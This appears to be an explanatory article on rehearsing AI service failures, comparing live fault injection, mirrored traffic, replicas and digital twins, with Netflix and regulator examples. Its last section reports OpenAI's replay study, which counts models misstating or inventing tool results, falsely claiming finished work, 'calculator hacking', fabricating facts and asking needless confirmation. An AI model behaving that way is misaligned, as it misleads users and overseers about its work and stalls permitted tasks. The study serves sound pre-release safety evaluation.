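# Shadow traffic, staging replicas and digital twins as lower-risk settings for AI failure exercises

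## What an AI failure exercise is and where it can be run

An AI failure exercise is a planned test in which an organisation makes one of its AI services fail, or seem to fail, to see how the people and systems around it cope. The organisation checks whether the alarms go off, whether a backup takes over, whether staff know what to do and whether customers still get an answer.

A bank might have a customer-service assistant that depends on a language model run by an outside company. When a customer types a question into the bank's app, the bank's software adds some account details, sends everything to the model company and displays the reply. The assistant handles most routine questions, so the bank has let its call centre shrink over the past two years. Its managers want to know what would happen if the model became very slow one Monday morning or started giving wrong answers. They could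 find out by causing the failure in the live service, but some of the customers affected would be trying to stop a stolen card. The managers would therefore rather test a copy first, though whether that works depends on what they want to learn.

### Injecting the fault

Fault injection means deliberately introducing an error, delay, outage or wrong answer at a chosen point in a system. For the bank, the natural point is the connection to the model company, where engineers can place a small program that tampers with requests and replies. The program can drop a request so that no answer comes back, hold a reply for twenty seconds, or replace a reply with a fluent but false one, for instance that a transfer abroad costs £5 when it costs £25.

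When an answer is missing or late, a bank's existing systems time out, log an error and alert an engineer. A plausible wrong answer triggers none of these responses, because it arrives on time and in the right format, with a code that marks the request as successful. Only somebody who knows the real fee can tell that anything has failed.

This makes wrong answers by far the hardest fault to exercise. The organisers have to write false replies that are plausible enough to pass as correct, and record each one beside the correct reply, because nothing else in the system will distinguish them. The result may also be hard to interpret. If nobody complains for three days, customers may not have noticed the errors, or may have noticed and not reported them. On a live service, the damage also outlasts the exercise. An outage mostly stops harming people soon after the bank ends it, but a customer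 who has read the wrong fee may act on it the following week, so the bank has to trace everyone it misled and give them the correct information.

### The settings

A live exercise runs on the service that real customers are using at that moment. The bank might delay replies to one customer in a hundred for ten minutes, with an engineer ready to stop the exercise. Netflix similarly injects faults into its streaming service. Everything in a live exercise is real, but here too caution limits what the bank can learn. Delaying replies to one per cent of customers will not produce enough calls to overwhelm a call centre, so the exercise cannot test how the centre would cope with a surge.

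Mirrored traffic, also called shadow traffic, consists of copies of live requests sent to a second system, whose answers the bank discards. The customer sees only the first system's reply, so engineers can do what they like to the second. Replay is similar, but engineers feed the system recorded requests or conversations later. In both cases, the second system must not act on the world. If a customer asks the assistant to freeze a card, both systems receive the request, but only the first may freeze it. Engineers therefore disable or fake the parts that send payments, letters and instructions, which leaves those parts untested. Some risk also remains, because the copies can slow down the real service if both systems share a request allowance at the model company.

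A staging replica is a separate copy of the production system (the one that serves customers), usually smaller, on which teams test software before release. The bank can break it as often as it likes. But its traffic comes from scripts and testers, and its settings tend to drift from those in production as engineers fix something in one system and forget to make the same fix in the other.

A digital twin is a model of a particular real system, which its operators keep up to date with data from that system and use to predict its behaviour. The bank's twin might use this morning's call volumes, the staff rota and the assistant's response times to calculate how long the phone queue would grow if the assistant stopped at nine. The twin does not need to include the assistant itself and can use equations to represent it.

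In a simulated business environment, by contrast, the assistant can be the real system, while the company, shop or service desk around it is artificial. Software plays the customers, suppliers or colleagues. Each customer is a simulated user, meaning a language model or scripted program playing that role.

Firms build all of these differently, so the table gives the usual case for a bank like the one above.

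| | Live service | Mirrored traffic | Staging replica | Digital twin | Simulated business environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Real | Real, in a second copy | Real, often a newer version | Modelled | Real for the assistant, invented for the rest |
| Configuration | Real | Close copy, with outward actions disabled | Similar, with drift | Modelled on real settings | Invented |
| Data | Real | Real requests | Samples or invented records | Regular feed from the real system | Invented |
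| Load | Real | Real volume, minus any reaction to the fault | Generated, usually smaller | Calculated | Whatever the testers choose |
| Users | Real | Real requests, but nobody reads the answers | Testers or scripts | Modelled | Simulated users |
| Staff | Real | Engineers only | Engineers, and others by invitation | Modelled | Software, or invited staff |
| Outside parties | Real | Usually the model company; stand-ins for the rest | Test accounts or stand-ins | Modelled | Software |

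An exercise can easily use real code, but it is harder to involve the real people in the last three rows. Only the live service has all of them doing their ordinary jobs.

### Open and closed loop

The difference between open-loop and closed-loop tests explains much of what the copies miss. In an open-loop test, the testers fix the inputs beforehand or take them from elsewhere, and the inputs do not change in response to the tested system. In a closed-loop test, users, systems or staff react to the tested system, and their reactions become its next inputs.

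An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose customers send the bank's assistant 20 questions a second and the model normally replies in 2 seconds. The number of questions in progress is the arrival rate times the reply time, so 20 × 2 = 40. The bank's software can hold 500. If the engineers slowed the model so that each reply took 20 seconds, with mirrored traffic they would see 20 × 20 = 400 questions in progress. That is high but within the limit, so they would conclude that the assistant survives a tenfold slowdown.

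On the live service it would not, because customers who have waited ten seconds without a reply send the question again. If each does so once and the first request keeps running, arrivals double to 40 a second and the number of requests in progress rises toward 800. The software reaches its capacity well before that. Nobody resent a question in the mirrored test, because the customers whose questions the engineers copied were all getting prompt replies from the healthy system.

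The call centre is also part of the loop. If one question in twenty leads to a phone call, the centre gets one call a second. At five minutes a call, 300 staff will be on the phone at once, in a call centre that has been shrinking for two years. They may well look up answers with the same assistant. If customers keep resending questions after the model has recovered, they can keep the system overloaded. Engineers call this a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after the original fault has gone.

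A staging replica can be run open loop or closed loop. A script that sends 20 questions a second however the system responds is open loop, while simulated users who wait, lose patience and try again close the loop. But whoever writes the simulated users has to guess how patient they are, and in the example above, whether the system fails depends on that guess. The difference between the exercise and real use is even larger when the failure is a wrong answer. Mirrored traffic can show whether an automatic filter catches the £5 fee, but not whether a customer would have believed it.

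### Fidelity

Fidelity is better understood as how closely a test setting reproduces the real system in the respects that matter for the question at hand than as a position on a single scale of realism. If the managers ask whether the assistant switches to a backup model once a reply takes more than eight seconds, a replica with a tenth of the traffic may be faithful enough. The same replica cannot show whether the call centre would cope, however closely it copies the software, because it does not include the call centre.

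The bank can measure fidelity in this sense by running the same test on the replica and the live system and comparing the results against a tolerance it set beforehand. For example, it could delay replies by five seconds for a small share of live customers, do the same on a replica with simulated users, and record how long the software takes to switch to the backup and what share of customers give up. The tolerance might be a difference of 5 seconds in switching time and 3 percentage points in the share who give up. A replica could easily pass on switching time and fail on the share who give up, in which case the bank should trust it only for how the software behaves. The bank has to set the tolerance before the test because a team that has just spent six months building a replica will find almost any gap forgivable.

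The bank has to show that the replica matches the live system, and finding no difference in a small test is not evidence of a match. Suppose 12% of 200 live customers give up and 13% of 200 simulated ones do. A standard statistical test would find no significant difference, but the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 6.5 points either way, so the true gap could be more than twice the tolerance. With 5,000 conversations on each side, the margin shrinks to about 1.3 points, the plausible gap runs from roughly −0.3 to 2.3 points, and the bank can say that the replica is within tolerance.

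Checking the replica's accuracy takes a live test, which the replica was meant to avoid. The bank can partly get round this by comparing the replica with the live system on mild faults, where a live test is fairly harmless, and then testing severe faults on the replica alone. It can also wait for a real outage and see whether the replica would have predicted it. But accuracy on mild faults may not carry over to severe ones, because people have thresholds. A replica that matches customers' behaviour at a five-second delay may be badly off at sixty seconds, when they stop waiting and phone instead.

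### What an exercise is worth

The choice of setting then becomes a sum:

value of an exercise = (chance of exposing a flaw × loss avoided) − (chance of causing harm × size of harm) − cost

Fidelity affects the first term, the chance of exposing a flaw. This is the chance that the flaw exists times the chance that the setting would show it, which is zero for some flaws in some settings. Safer settings affect the middle term.

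With invented figures again, suppose a live exercise with slow replies has a 60% chance of exposing a flaw that would otherwise cost the bank and its customers £2 million, a 10% chance of doing £3 million of harm, and a cost of £50,000 to run. Its value is £1.2 million − £300,000 − £50,000 = £850,000. A staging replica costs £100,000 and does no harm, but has only a 20% chance of exposing the flaw, so its value is £300,000. The live exercise is the better choice unless its chance of doing harm exceeds about 28%. If the fault is instead wrong answers about fees and debts, with a 50% chance of doing £5 million of harm and the other figures unchanged, the value of the live exercise falls to −£1.35 million and the replica is clearly better. So the same bank might sensibly test slow replies live and wrong answers on a replica.

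Nobody will know these quantities precisely. The chance of exposing a flaw is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on flaws nobody has found yet. If managers cancel the live exercise because the replica showed nothing wrong, any loss from a flaw they missed should also be counted against the replica, but the sum leaves it out.

A different objection is that a live exercise benefits the bank and its customers in general, while the harm falls on whoever is using the app at the time. Those people have usually not agreed to take part and do not know that they are doing so. Even if the benefits outweigh the harm overall, that does not settle whether the bank may do this to them. It could ask for volunteers, perhaps among employees who bank with it, but volunteers who expect trouble will behave differently from a customer who has just lost a card, which makes the exercise somewhat less realistic.

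### The Bank of England and G7 plans

Financial authorities are now making this choice for whole sectors. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, is making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability, and that shared technologies and providers are tying firms more closely together. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank will include a frontier-AI scenario in its 2027 operational resilience stress test to examine how firms and the wider sector respond to disruption and restore their services. In research by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next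 two years.

The test is unlikely to take down any bank's systems. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page, participation is voluntary, and in 2024 the participants modelled the impact of hypothetical disruptions, supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops. The 2022 round used a disruption to the integrity of payment data, which is similar to an AI system giving a plausible wrong answer. If the 2027 round keeps to this format, participants will model the disruption on paper and managers will discuss it. The scenario also seems to be mainly about cyber incidents, so the bank in the example could take part without anyone mentioning its assistant.

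The Bank has two related projects. One, also described in Business Quarter, is an exercise in December 2026 on how financial authorities would coordinate their responses to several simultaneous frontier-AI incidents. The other is the Bank's next system-wide exploratory scenario, a separate test of how shocks spread through the financial sector. Turmoil from AI is one option for that scenario, though Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) quotes a source who said the Bank had made no decision.

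The G7 has chosen tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a scenario without running any system. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced them on 16 October 2026 but gave no date for them (EconoTimes, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2026). They are meant to test how the financial system would withstand AI-driven cyber attacks (Colliander, *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, 2026). The official communiqué mentioned only a discussion of how frontier AI affects cyber risk and of ways to strengthen collective preparedness (quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *G7*). The G7's cyber experts had already completed a cross-border coordination exercise in May (Bank of Canada, *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)*, 2026).

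In a tabletop exercise, unlike with mirrored traffic, the code, data and load are imaginary, but the staff and outside parties are real people who can surprise one another, which can be useful. The FCA and the Ministry of Defence took about 120 leaders through a scenario of damaged subsea cables and false satellite signals. *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (YAC News, 2026) reports the FCA's chief executive as saying that many plans firms had made on their own failed. This is the organiser's own assessment, and the plans might have done better or worse in practice. Afterwards, the regulator also asked whether firms could rely on their backups if many of them turned to one provider at once, a question that applies directly to the bank's assistant. If the model company fails, the bank's competitors will be turning to the same few alternatives. Even a live exercise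 at a single bank would miss this problem, because other firms' assistants would be working normally that day. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international watchdog, has also urged firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them or their shared technology at once, as Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

A tabletop exercise cannot show whether the software does what the participants believe it does. To test this, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo simulated attacks on their live production systems.

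## Mirrored traffic compared with Netflix's live fault injection

Netflix has deliberately broken parts of its live service for years, and its engineers have published detailed accounts of how they do it. The experiments described here test the defences that a bank would build around its assistant, such as abandoning a slow request and showing something simpler. This makes them a useful comparison for mirrored traffic, even though they do not involve an AI model.

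### Netflix's experiments on real viewers

The Netflix app depends on hundreds of small programs, called services, that send requests to one another. The bookmarks service, for example, records where each viewer stopped watching. If it fails, people should still be able to watch, though they will have to find their place again. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) uses this service to explain how Netflix tests whether such an assumption is true.

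Netflix's ChAP platform picks 1% of active users at random to receive the fault and another 1% as a control group. It then builds two small copies of the server cluster that calls the bookmarks service, one for each group of users. If the main cluster has 180 servers, each copy has two. A program at the entrance to the system labels every request from the chosen users so that it goes to the right copy. For users in the fault group, the label also includes an instruction to fail any call to the bookmarks service.

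Engineers then compare how many videos the two groups start per second. Viewing rises and falls over the day in both groups, so a clear gap between them probably comes from the fault. The measure is also easy to act on. In *A Sticky Situation*, a talk published in 2021, Tucker pointed out that engineers find it hard to decide whether a 3% rise in processor use matters, and much easier once they can see whether customers can still watch.

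A chosen user stays in the same group for the whole experiment, usually 45 minutes to an hour. Netflix's older tests of new software assigned each request separately, so if one failed, the retry would probably reach a healthy server and succeed. This protected the customer but could hide the fault. Under the newer method, every retry hits the same fault, which makes the experiment riskier for customers but more informative for engineers. In one experiment, engineers saw four reported errors for every video that failed to start, because devices were retrying automatically.

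ChAP runs its experiments only between 9 and 5 on weekdays, when engineers are likely to be at work. It keeps their combined share of traffic below 5% in any region and stops an experiment early if it detects too much harm to customers. Netflix's usual monitoring data lagged by about five minutes, which was too slow for this, so the team set up a separate count that updates every second. Tucker showed one experiment that ChAP had stopped after about two and a half minutes.

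### What the live experiments found

According to Basiri and colleagues, the experiments exposed several wrongly set timeouts and some services that mattered more to the business than their owners had intended. In one experiment, engineers added about 900 milliseconds to the calls from one service to another. Each server keeps a small pool of workers for such calls, ten by default. If a call normally takes 50 milliseconds (an invented figure), ten workers can make 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 calls a second. With the delay, each call takes 0.95 seconds and the limit falls to about 10 a second. In Netflix's experiment, all the workers were soon stuck waiting. The server rejected further calls and showed viewers default content, and for a while it stopped trying the calls at all. The engineers solved this by shortening the timeout, which frees each worker sooner.

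The paper gives examples like this one but no totals for experiments or flaws, so it does not show how often live experiments reveal flaws.

In an earlier essay, *Chaos Engineering*, Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) make the case for experimenting on the live service. They explain that Netflix could not reproduce its whole system for a test. They argue that even a company that can do so should still experiment in production, because artificial users behave differently from real ones and the network settings may differ too. They also describe two failures, based on real ones at Netflix, that arise between services rather than inside any of them. In one, a server slows down, and the program calling it runs out of memory storing unsent requests. In the other, a cache (a store of recent answers kept for reuse) saves a temporary error from a service and returns it to everyone who later makes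 the same request.

This is a good argument against relying on a small test system with light traffic, but it does not show that finding all these flaws requires real viewers. Whether workers became blocked depended only on the timeout, the speed of the calls and the number of calls per server, so mirrored traffic at full volume would probably have exposed the problem. It could not have shown that a supposedly minor service was essential if the only sign was that people could no longer watch.

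Practitioners disagree about whether to run fault-injection experiments in production. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on the subject, found that some would keep them in test or shadow environments because of the risk, while others consider testing in production the whole purpose of the experiments. The review concludes that production is generally preferable if engineers can control the fault.

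Live experiments have gaps too. Netflix once made a service return errors and found that the system coped. It later had an incident because none of that service's servers were listed in its internal directory, a failure the experiment had not imitated. An experiment that measures only total video starts could miss a failure limited to one rare brand of television, because the total would barely change. ChAP's automatically generated experiments leave out faults that engineers already expect to hurt viewers, which must include some of the worst ones. The fault injection also produces only errors and delays, whereas an AI assistant can fail by giving a wrong answer. Tucker described a separate feature that Netflix uses to check changes to its data by feeding altered data to chosen users. The same method could presumably insert wrong answers, but these could harm the users who received them.

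### How mirroring works

Mirroring also begins with a program through which every request passes, in this case a proxy that forwards requests to the right server. In an example from Istio, a widely used system for managing proxies, a service has two versions. The proxy forwards each request to version 1 and sends a duplicate to version 2, adding "-shadow" to the duplicate's address to distinguish it from the original. The proxy passes version 1's reply to the user. Version 2 does the same work and also replies, but the proxy discards its reply. The operator can mirror all requests or only a percentage of them.

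Engineers call this "fire and forget". The duplicate travels outside the request's critical path, so the user does not wait for it. Envoy Gateway's *HTTPRoute Request Mirroring* states that the proxy always ignores the mirror's responses. Cortex's *Requests mirroring to secondary cluster* explains that the second system's speed and failures do not affect requests to the first.

For a failure exercise, engineers inject the fault only into version 2. Cane (2026), an engineer who recommends mirroring, calls it "one of the safest ways" to test changes to a live service. Mirroring is also available for AI systems. agentgateway's *Mirroring* describes it as a feature of a gateway for traffic to models and tools, roughly where the bank would put it.

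### Blocking side effects and keeping the data in step

The copy runs the same software as the live system, so it will try to do everything the live system does. Google's guide to deployment and testing warns that if a shop mirrors requests to its payment service, customers could pay twice. Statsig's *Shadow deployment* also lists duplicate emails and webhooks (automatic messages from one company's software to another's).

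Engineers usually replace each outside party with a stub, a small program that returns a prepared reply, or connect the copy to a test account. A stub that confirms every payment in a tenth of a second cannot show what happens when the payment company is slow. Stubs are a particular problem for an AI assistant that reads each reply before deciding what to do next. If the stub always reports success, engineers never see how the assistant would explain a failed payment to a customer.

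Database writes are harder to handle. Suppose a customer has £100 and transfers £80. The live system records the transfer, but the engineers have blocked the copy from writing anything, so its records still show £100. The customer then tries to transfer another £50. The live system rejects the transfer, the copy approves it, and the comparison flags an error although the software is working correctly.

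Letting the copy write to its own database solves this for a while. But that database starts from a snapshot of the live one, and customers keep making transfers while engineers load it. OpenSearch's *Replay captured traffic*, a guide to moving data between systems, describes replaying the missed traffic to close this gap, and warns that starting the replay too early can cause ordering problems. At the bank, a withdrawal might arrive before the deposit that covered it. Statsig recommends fresh snapshots or a continuous feed of changes from the live database.

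A failure exercise also makes the copy's data differ from the live system's. If the copy is down for ten minutes, it misses ten minutes of transfers, and engineers have to bring its data up to date before they can trust any further comparison.

The copy's cache also diverges from the live system's. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000. If engineers start a copy with an empty cache and send it full traffic, its database will face all 3,000 requests a second, and the copy may collapse under a load that the live system handles every day.

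### Why retries make the difference

*Open Versus Closed* (Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter, 2006) distinguishes between open and closed loops in the programs that generate load for tests. In its closed workloads, each user waits for an answer, thinks for a while and only then sends another request. Its experiments showed a "vast difference in behavior" between the two, although system designers generally paid little attention to which they were using. Brooker, an Amazon engineer, considers the distinction one of the most important concepts in systems performance (*Open and Closed, Omission and Collapse*, 2023).

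In a purely closed workload, a slow system receives fewer requests. If 600 bank employees each wait 2 seconds for the assistant's reply and spend 28 seconds reading it, they send 600 ÷ 30 = 20 requests a second. If replies take 32 seconds, they send only 10. A slowed mirrored copy would still receive 20, so it would look worse than the real service. Retries have the opposite effect, as in the earlier example of the slow assistant, and make the copy look better than the real service.

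In an invented example, a model service can handle 1,200 requests a second and normally receives 1,000. If a request fails, the caller's software retries it up to three times. When the service is overloaded, it still processes 1,200 requests a second, but only 600 of its answers are useful because the rest go to callers who have already given up.

A fault stops the service for 30 seconds. Every attempt fails, so each new request leads to four attempts, and the load builds up to 4,000 attempts a second. When the fault ends, the service can still give only 600 useful answers a second, so 85% of attempts fail. That is slightly fewer than during the fault, so there are slightly fewer retries, and the load falls to about 3,190 attempts a second, then 3,010, then 2,950, but never returns to 1,000.

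To find where it settles, let p be the share of attempts that fail. A request goes unanswered only if all four attempts fail, which has a probability of p⁴ if the attempts are independent. The service answers 600 of every 1,000 requests, so:

1 − p⁴ = 0.6, which gives p ≈ 0.795

attempts per second = 1,000 × (1 + p + p² + p³) ≈ 2,930

Of these 2,930 attempts, the service answers 600 in time, works on another 600 too late and rejects about 1,730. Four in ten requests never get an answer, even though the fault is over and the service has enough capacity for every request's first attempt.

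Suppose the engineers inject the same fault into a mirrored copy instead. The copy receives 1,000 requests a second before, during and after the fault, because no one retries a request when the copy fails to answer it. The 30-second stop leaves a backlog of 30,000 requests. The copy then processes 1,200 requests a second while 1,000 arrive, so it clears the backlog in two and a half minutes. The engineers would report that the service recovers without help.

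The live service would recover only if new requests were cut to below 640 a second. At 640, half of all attempts fail, so with up to three retries the total is 640 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 1,200 attempts a second, exactly what the service can handle. Allowing one retry instead of three would not be enough, because about 1,630 attempts a second would still arrive.

A small live experiment of Netflix's kind could catch this problem. One per cent of users would send 10 requests a second to a small set of copied servers that can handle 12. Since their retries go to the same servers, the load would settle at about 29 attempts a second, reproducing the overload on a small scale. When the experiment ends, the users return to the main servers, which can easily absorb the extra attempts. But this works only if the part that becomes overloaded is among the copied servers, because 1% of users cannot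 overload something that all users share, such as the model company.

### Overloads that outlast their causes

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a general account of metastable failures like this one, with examples from years of operating large systems. Brooker (2021) thought it overstated how new the idea was, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew of similar problems, but he still considered the paper important.

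Huang and colleagues then searched hundreds of public incident reports for real cases. They identified 21 metastable failures and added one at Twitter that they could study from the inside. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. At least 4 of 15 major outages over a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, were metastable failures. These counts are approximate because many reports lacked detail and the researchers had to use their judgement. The counts also can't be used to estimate how often a brief overload becomes a lasting one, because companies rarely publish reports about overloads that clear up by themselves.

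The same researchers derived a safe level of load by dividing the system's capacity by the largest factor by which retries and similar effects can multiply the work. In the example above, this is 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300 requests a second. Below 300, the service will always recover once the fault has gone. The figure is lower than 640 because it allows for the worst case, in which every attempt fails. Few companies would pay for four times the capacity they normally need, so most accept some danger. The researchers also found that the example service, which has 20% spare capacity, cannot get stuck if the fault ends before retries have multiplied the load by 1.2. Engineers planning a live exercise can therefore keep the fault short enough to be safe, if they know how quickly callers retry.

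The Twitter failure began with a planned test of a core service at peak load on a busy day. As queues grew, the servers spent more time clearing memory, which slowed them and made the queues longer. Engineers reduced the load three times, but the success rate stayed below target for many minutes until the service restarted. This loop was inside the servers and did not need retries, so a copy of the service under the same load might also have shown it.

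AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a similar phase in the outage of 19–20 October 2025. Two automated programs interfered with each other and left DynamoDB, a database on which many AWS services depend, with an empty network address. Engineers had restored the address by 2:25 a.m., but by then the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many of them. It keeps a lease on each server, and the leases had been expiring while the database was unreachable. The system tried to re-establish them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m., engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting machines, which emptied the queues. The system had all its leases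 back by 5:28, three hours after engineers had fixed the original fault.

The repeated work in this phase came from Amazon's own software, not customer retries. A copy receiving mirrored customer requests would have shown the collapse only if it also had its own management system and a comparably large number of servers to manage. AWS is now adding tests of this recovery process to its existing tests at scale.

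AWS had designed its customer support site to keep working without a certain account system if that system failed to respond properly. During the outage, the account system did respond, but with invalid information, and the site locked out legitimate users. An exercise limited to errors and delays would have missed this failure, whether it ran on a live service or a copy.

### Adding the retries to the copy

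Defenders of mirroring can reply that retries follow rules, so engineers could model them and add them to the copied traffic. There is good evidence that this can work. Huang and colleagues reproduced several kinds of metastable failure in small test applications. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) combine queueing equations, simulators and imitation services, and use a simple but realistic example to show how an engineer can predict the conditions that make a service vulnerable. In *Modeling Metastability*, Haeberlen (2025) sketches a simpler model that predicts whether a system has metastable states.

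To do this, the bank would need a program to read the copy's replies, which the mirror now discards, detect when one is late or missing, and resend the request as the caller would have. The program would also have to remove the retries already in the mirrored traffic, since callers sent those in response to the live system's delays.

The engineers would then need to know how long each caller waits, how many times it retries and how long it pauses between attempts. They would need this for every layer of software, because attempts multiply across layers. If the bank's app, server and gateway to the model company each make up to four attempts, one question can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. The engineers would also need to know how long the model company keeps working on requests that callers have abandoned, which the company may not tell them.

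The bank can look up most of the settings on its own side, and doing so is worthwhile in itself. At Netflix, Basiri and colleagues found some inconsistent timeouts by collecting the settings in one place, before running any experiments.

Finding out what people do is much harder. Suppose that in the example above the software never retries, but some customers whose question fails ask it once more. With the other figures unchanged, the service recovers if fewer than 40% of them ask again and stays overloaded if more than 40% do. A team that assumes 35% when the true figure is 45% will wrongly report that the service is safe. The team might find the true figure in the logs of a past outage or by running a brief live test on a small share of customers.

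A model also includes only the loops that somebody thought of. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) describes a scenario in which service A normally calls service B, which relies on service C. When C becomes overloaded, B starts returning errors, and A falls back on calling C directly. The fallback should have protected C, but it gives C more work and causes an outage. An engineer modelling only customers' retries would not have included this loop. A mirrored copy of the whole system would include it automatically, because the loop consists of the company's own software.

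### What mirroring tests well

Netflix has also compared methods on a single project, the replacement of the software interface behind its mobile apps. *Migrating Netflix to GraphQL Safely*, by Shin, Shikhare and Emmanuel, reports that engineers used a method similar to mirroring for part of the work. They sampled live requests, sent the same queries to the old and new systems and compared the answers. They also ran experiments on real users, like those ChAP runs. The engineers were testing new software rather than injecting faults, but the methods have the same strengths and weaknesses for both purposes.

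Comparing the answers revealed missing identifiers, wrongly encoded accents, and differences in dates, translations and decimal places. It also led the engineers to data missing because a timeout was too short. The engineers became more confident in the rules for which titles a customer could see, which depend on the customer's subscription and country and are hard to check by eye. Real requests helped because they contain combinations that no tester would think of. When engineers wrote queries by hand, they forgot to test some fields.

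Mirrored traffic could not show whether people still pressed play as often, or whether pages loaded before they lost interest. It also could not handle requests that change something or may return a different result each time. In these cases, Netflix experimented on real users, starting with very small groups for an hour and later running some experiments for a whole day.

Comparing answers also does not show which differences matter. The engineers sometimes could not say whether an empty list was more correct than a missing one. Tucker described another migration in which the new software returned the items in one list in a different order. The change stopped devices from obtaining the licence they needed to play a video, and an experiment on real users exposed the problem in about a minute. A comparison could have flagged the new order, but somebody would still have had to realise that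 such a harmless-looking change mattered.

Mirroring therefore works best when engineers can judge the result without seeing anyone react to it. Google's guide lists errors, performance and whether results match among the things mirroring can measure. Mirroring is especially good for finding crashes, because one strange request in a million may crash the software, and a million real requests are more likely to include that request than a tester's script is.

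The bank could usefully mirror a full day of customers' questions to a second assistant and cut off that assistant's main model at nine in the morning. Engineers could then see whether the software crashes, how many questions go unanswered while it switches to the backup model, and how much slower the replies become. They could also compare the backup's answers with those that customers received. The wording will differ even when both are right, so they would have to compare the substance, such as fees and deadlines. They should compare first questions separately from follow-ups, because a customer's second message responds to the live assistant's reply. OpenAI's replay of past conversations with an unreleased model has the same problem. If the backup gives the wrong fee for transfers abroad, the bank will learn this from real questions before any customer has relied on the answer.

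## OpenAI's replay of past conversations with an unreleased model

If the bank mirrors a day's questions to a second assistant, it learns how often that assistant gets the copied questions wrong, but not whether it would go wrong equally often with live customers. OpenAI has measured this gap for its own products. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI feeds old ChatGPT conversations to an unreleased model, counts how often it misbehaves, and compares the count with what the model does after release.

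Deployment Simulation forecasts a model's misbehaviour. It is not an outage drill, because nobody deliberately breaks a service and support staff have nothing to respond to. It matters here because few other replays have had their accuracy measured. The researchers recorded what the replay predicted, then checked it against hundreds of thousands of live conversations.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

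The researchers start with recent conversations between users and a model already in service. They pick a user's message at random, delete everything after it, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Suppose somebody asked ChatGPT how mortgages work, got a reply, and then asked it to look up current rates. If the researchers pick the user's second message, the new model receives the first question, the old model's reply and the request for rates, and writes its own answer to that request.

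An automated audit then searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add anything important to their list and settle on a grading instruction for each item. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, applies the instructions to every answer. If it marks 20 answers in 100,000 as harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. After release, the same model grades a sample of the new model's live answers, and the researchers compare the two rates. If the grader missed half of all cases both times, both rates would be too low, but the researchers could still compare them.

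The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's software first removed account identifiers and other identifying details. The researchers included only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. The bank's assistant would count as other companies' software, so the error rates below may not apply to it.

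OpenAI tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven concern content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm. The other nine mostly concern honesty and conduct, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished work.

### How good the forecasts were

The researchers compared the replay's forecasts with two others. One came from OpenAI's existing tests, which cover only nine of the content categories and use "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

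The replay predicted the direction of change better than the challenging prompts did. Among content categories whose live rate changed by at least 1.5×, it correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Part of the gap comes from one category, extremism, which accounts for three of the challenging prompts' six misses. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not predict a change. Without extremism, the score is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. For the other nine, the researchers ran the replay after the model's release.

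The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The GPT-5.2 column is also the forecast of no change.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
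| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best in the first row, where the rate at which the model misreported its tools tripled and the replay predicted the new rate to within 5%. It did worst in the last row, on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as though it had searched for something. The replay predicted a steep fall, but the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

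Across the 20 categories, the replay did not beat the forecast of no change. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the live result. If K of N live replies misbehave and the forecast rate was p, the penalty is:

penalty = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] ÷ N

The replay had the lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The researchers' preregistered test of whether the replay was better gave p = 0.6567. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the replay roughly two times in three.

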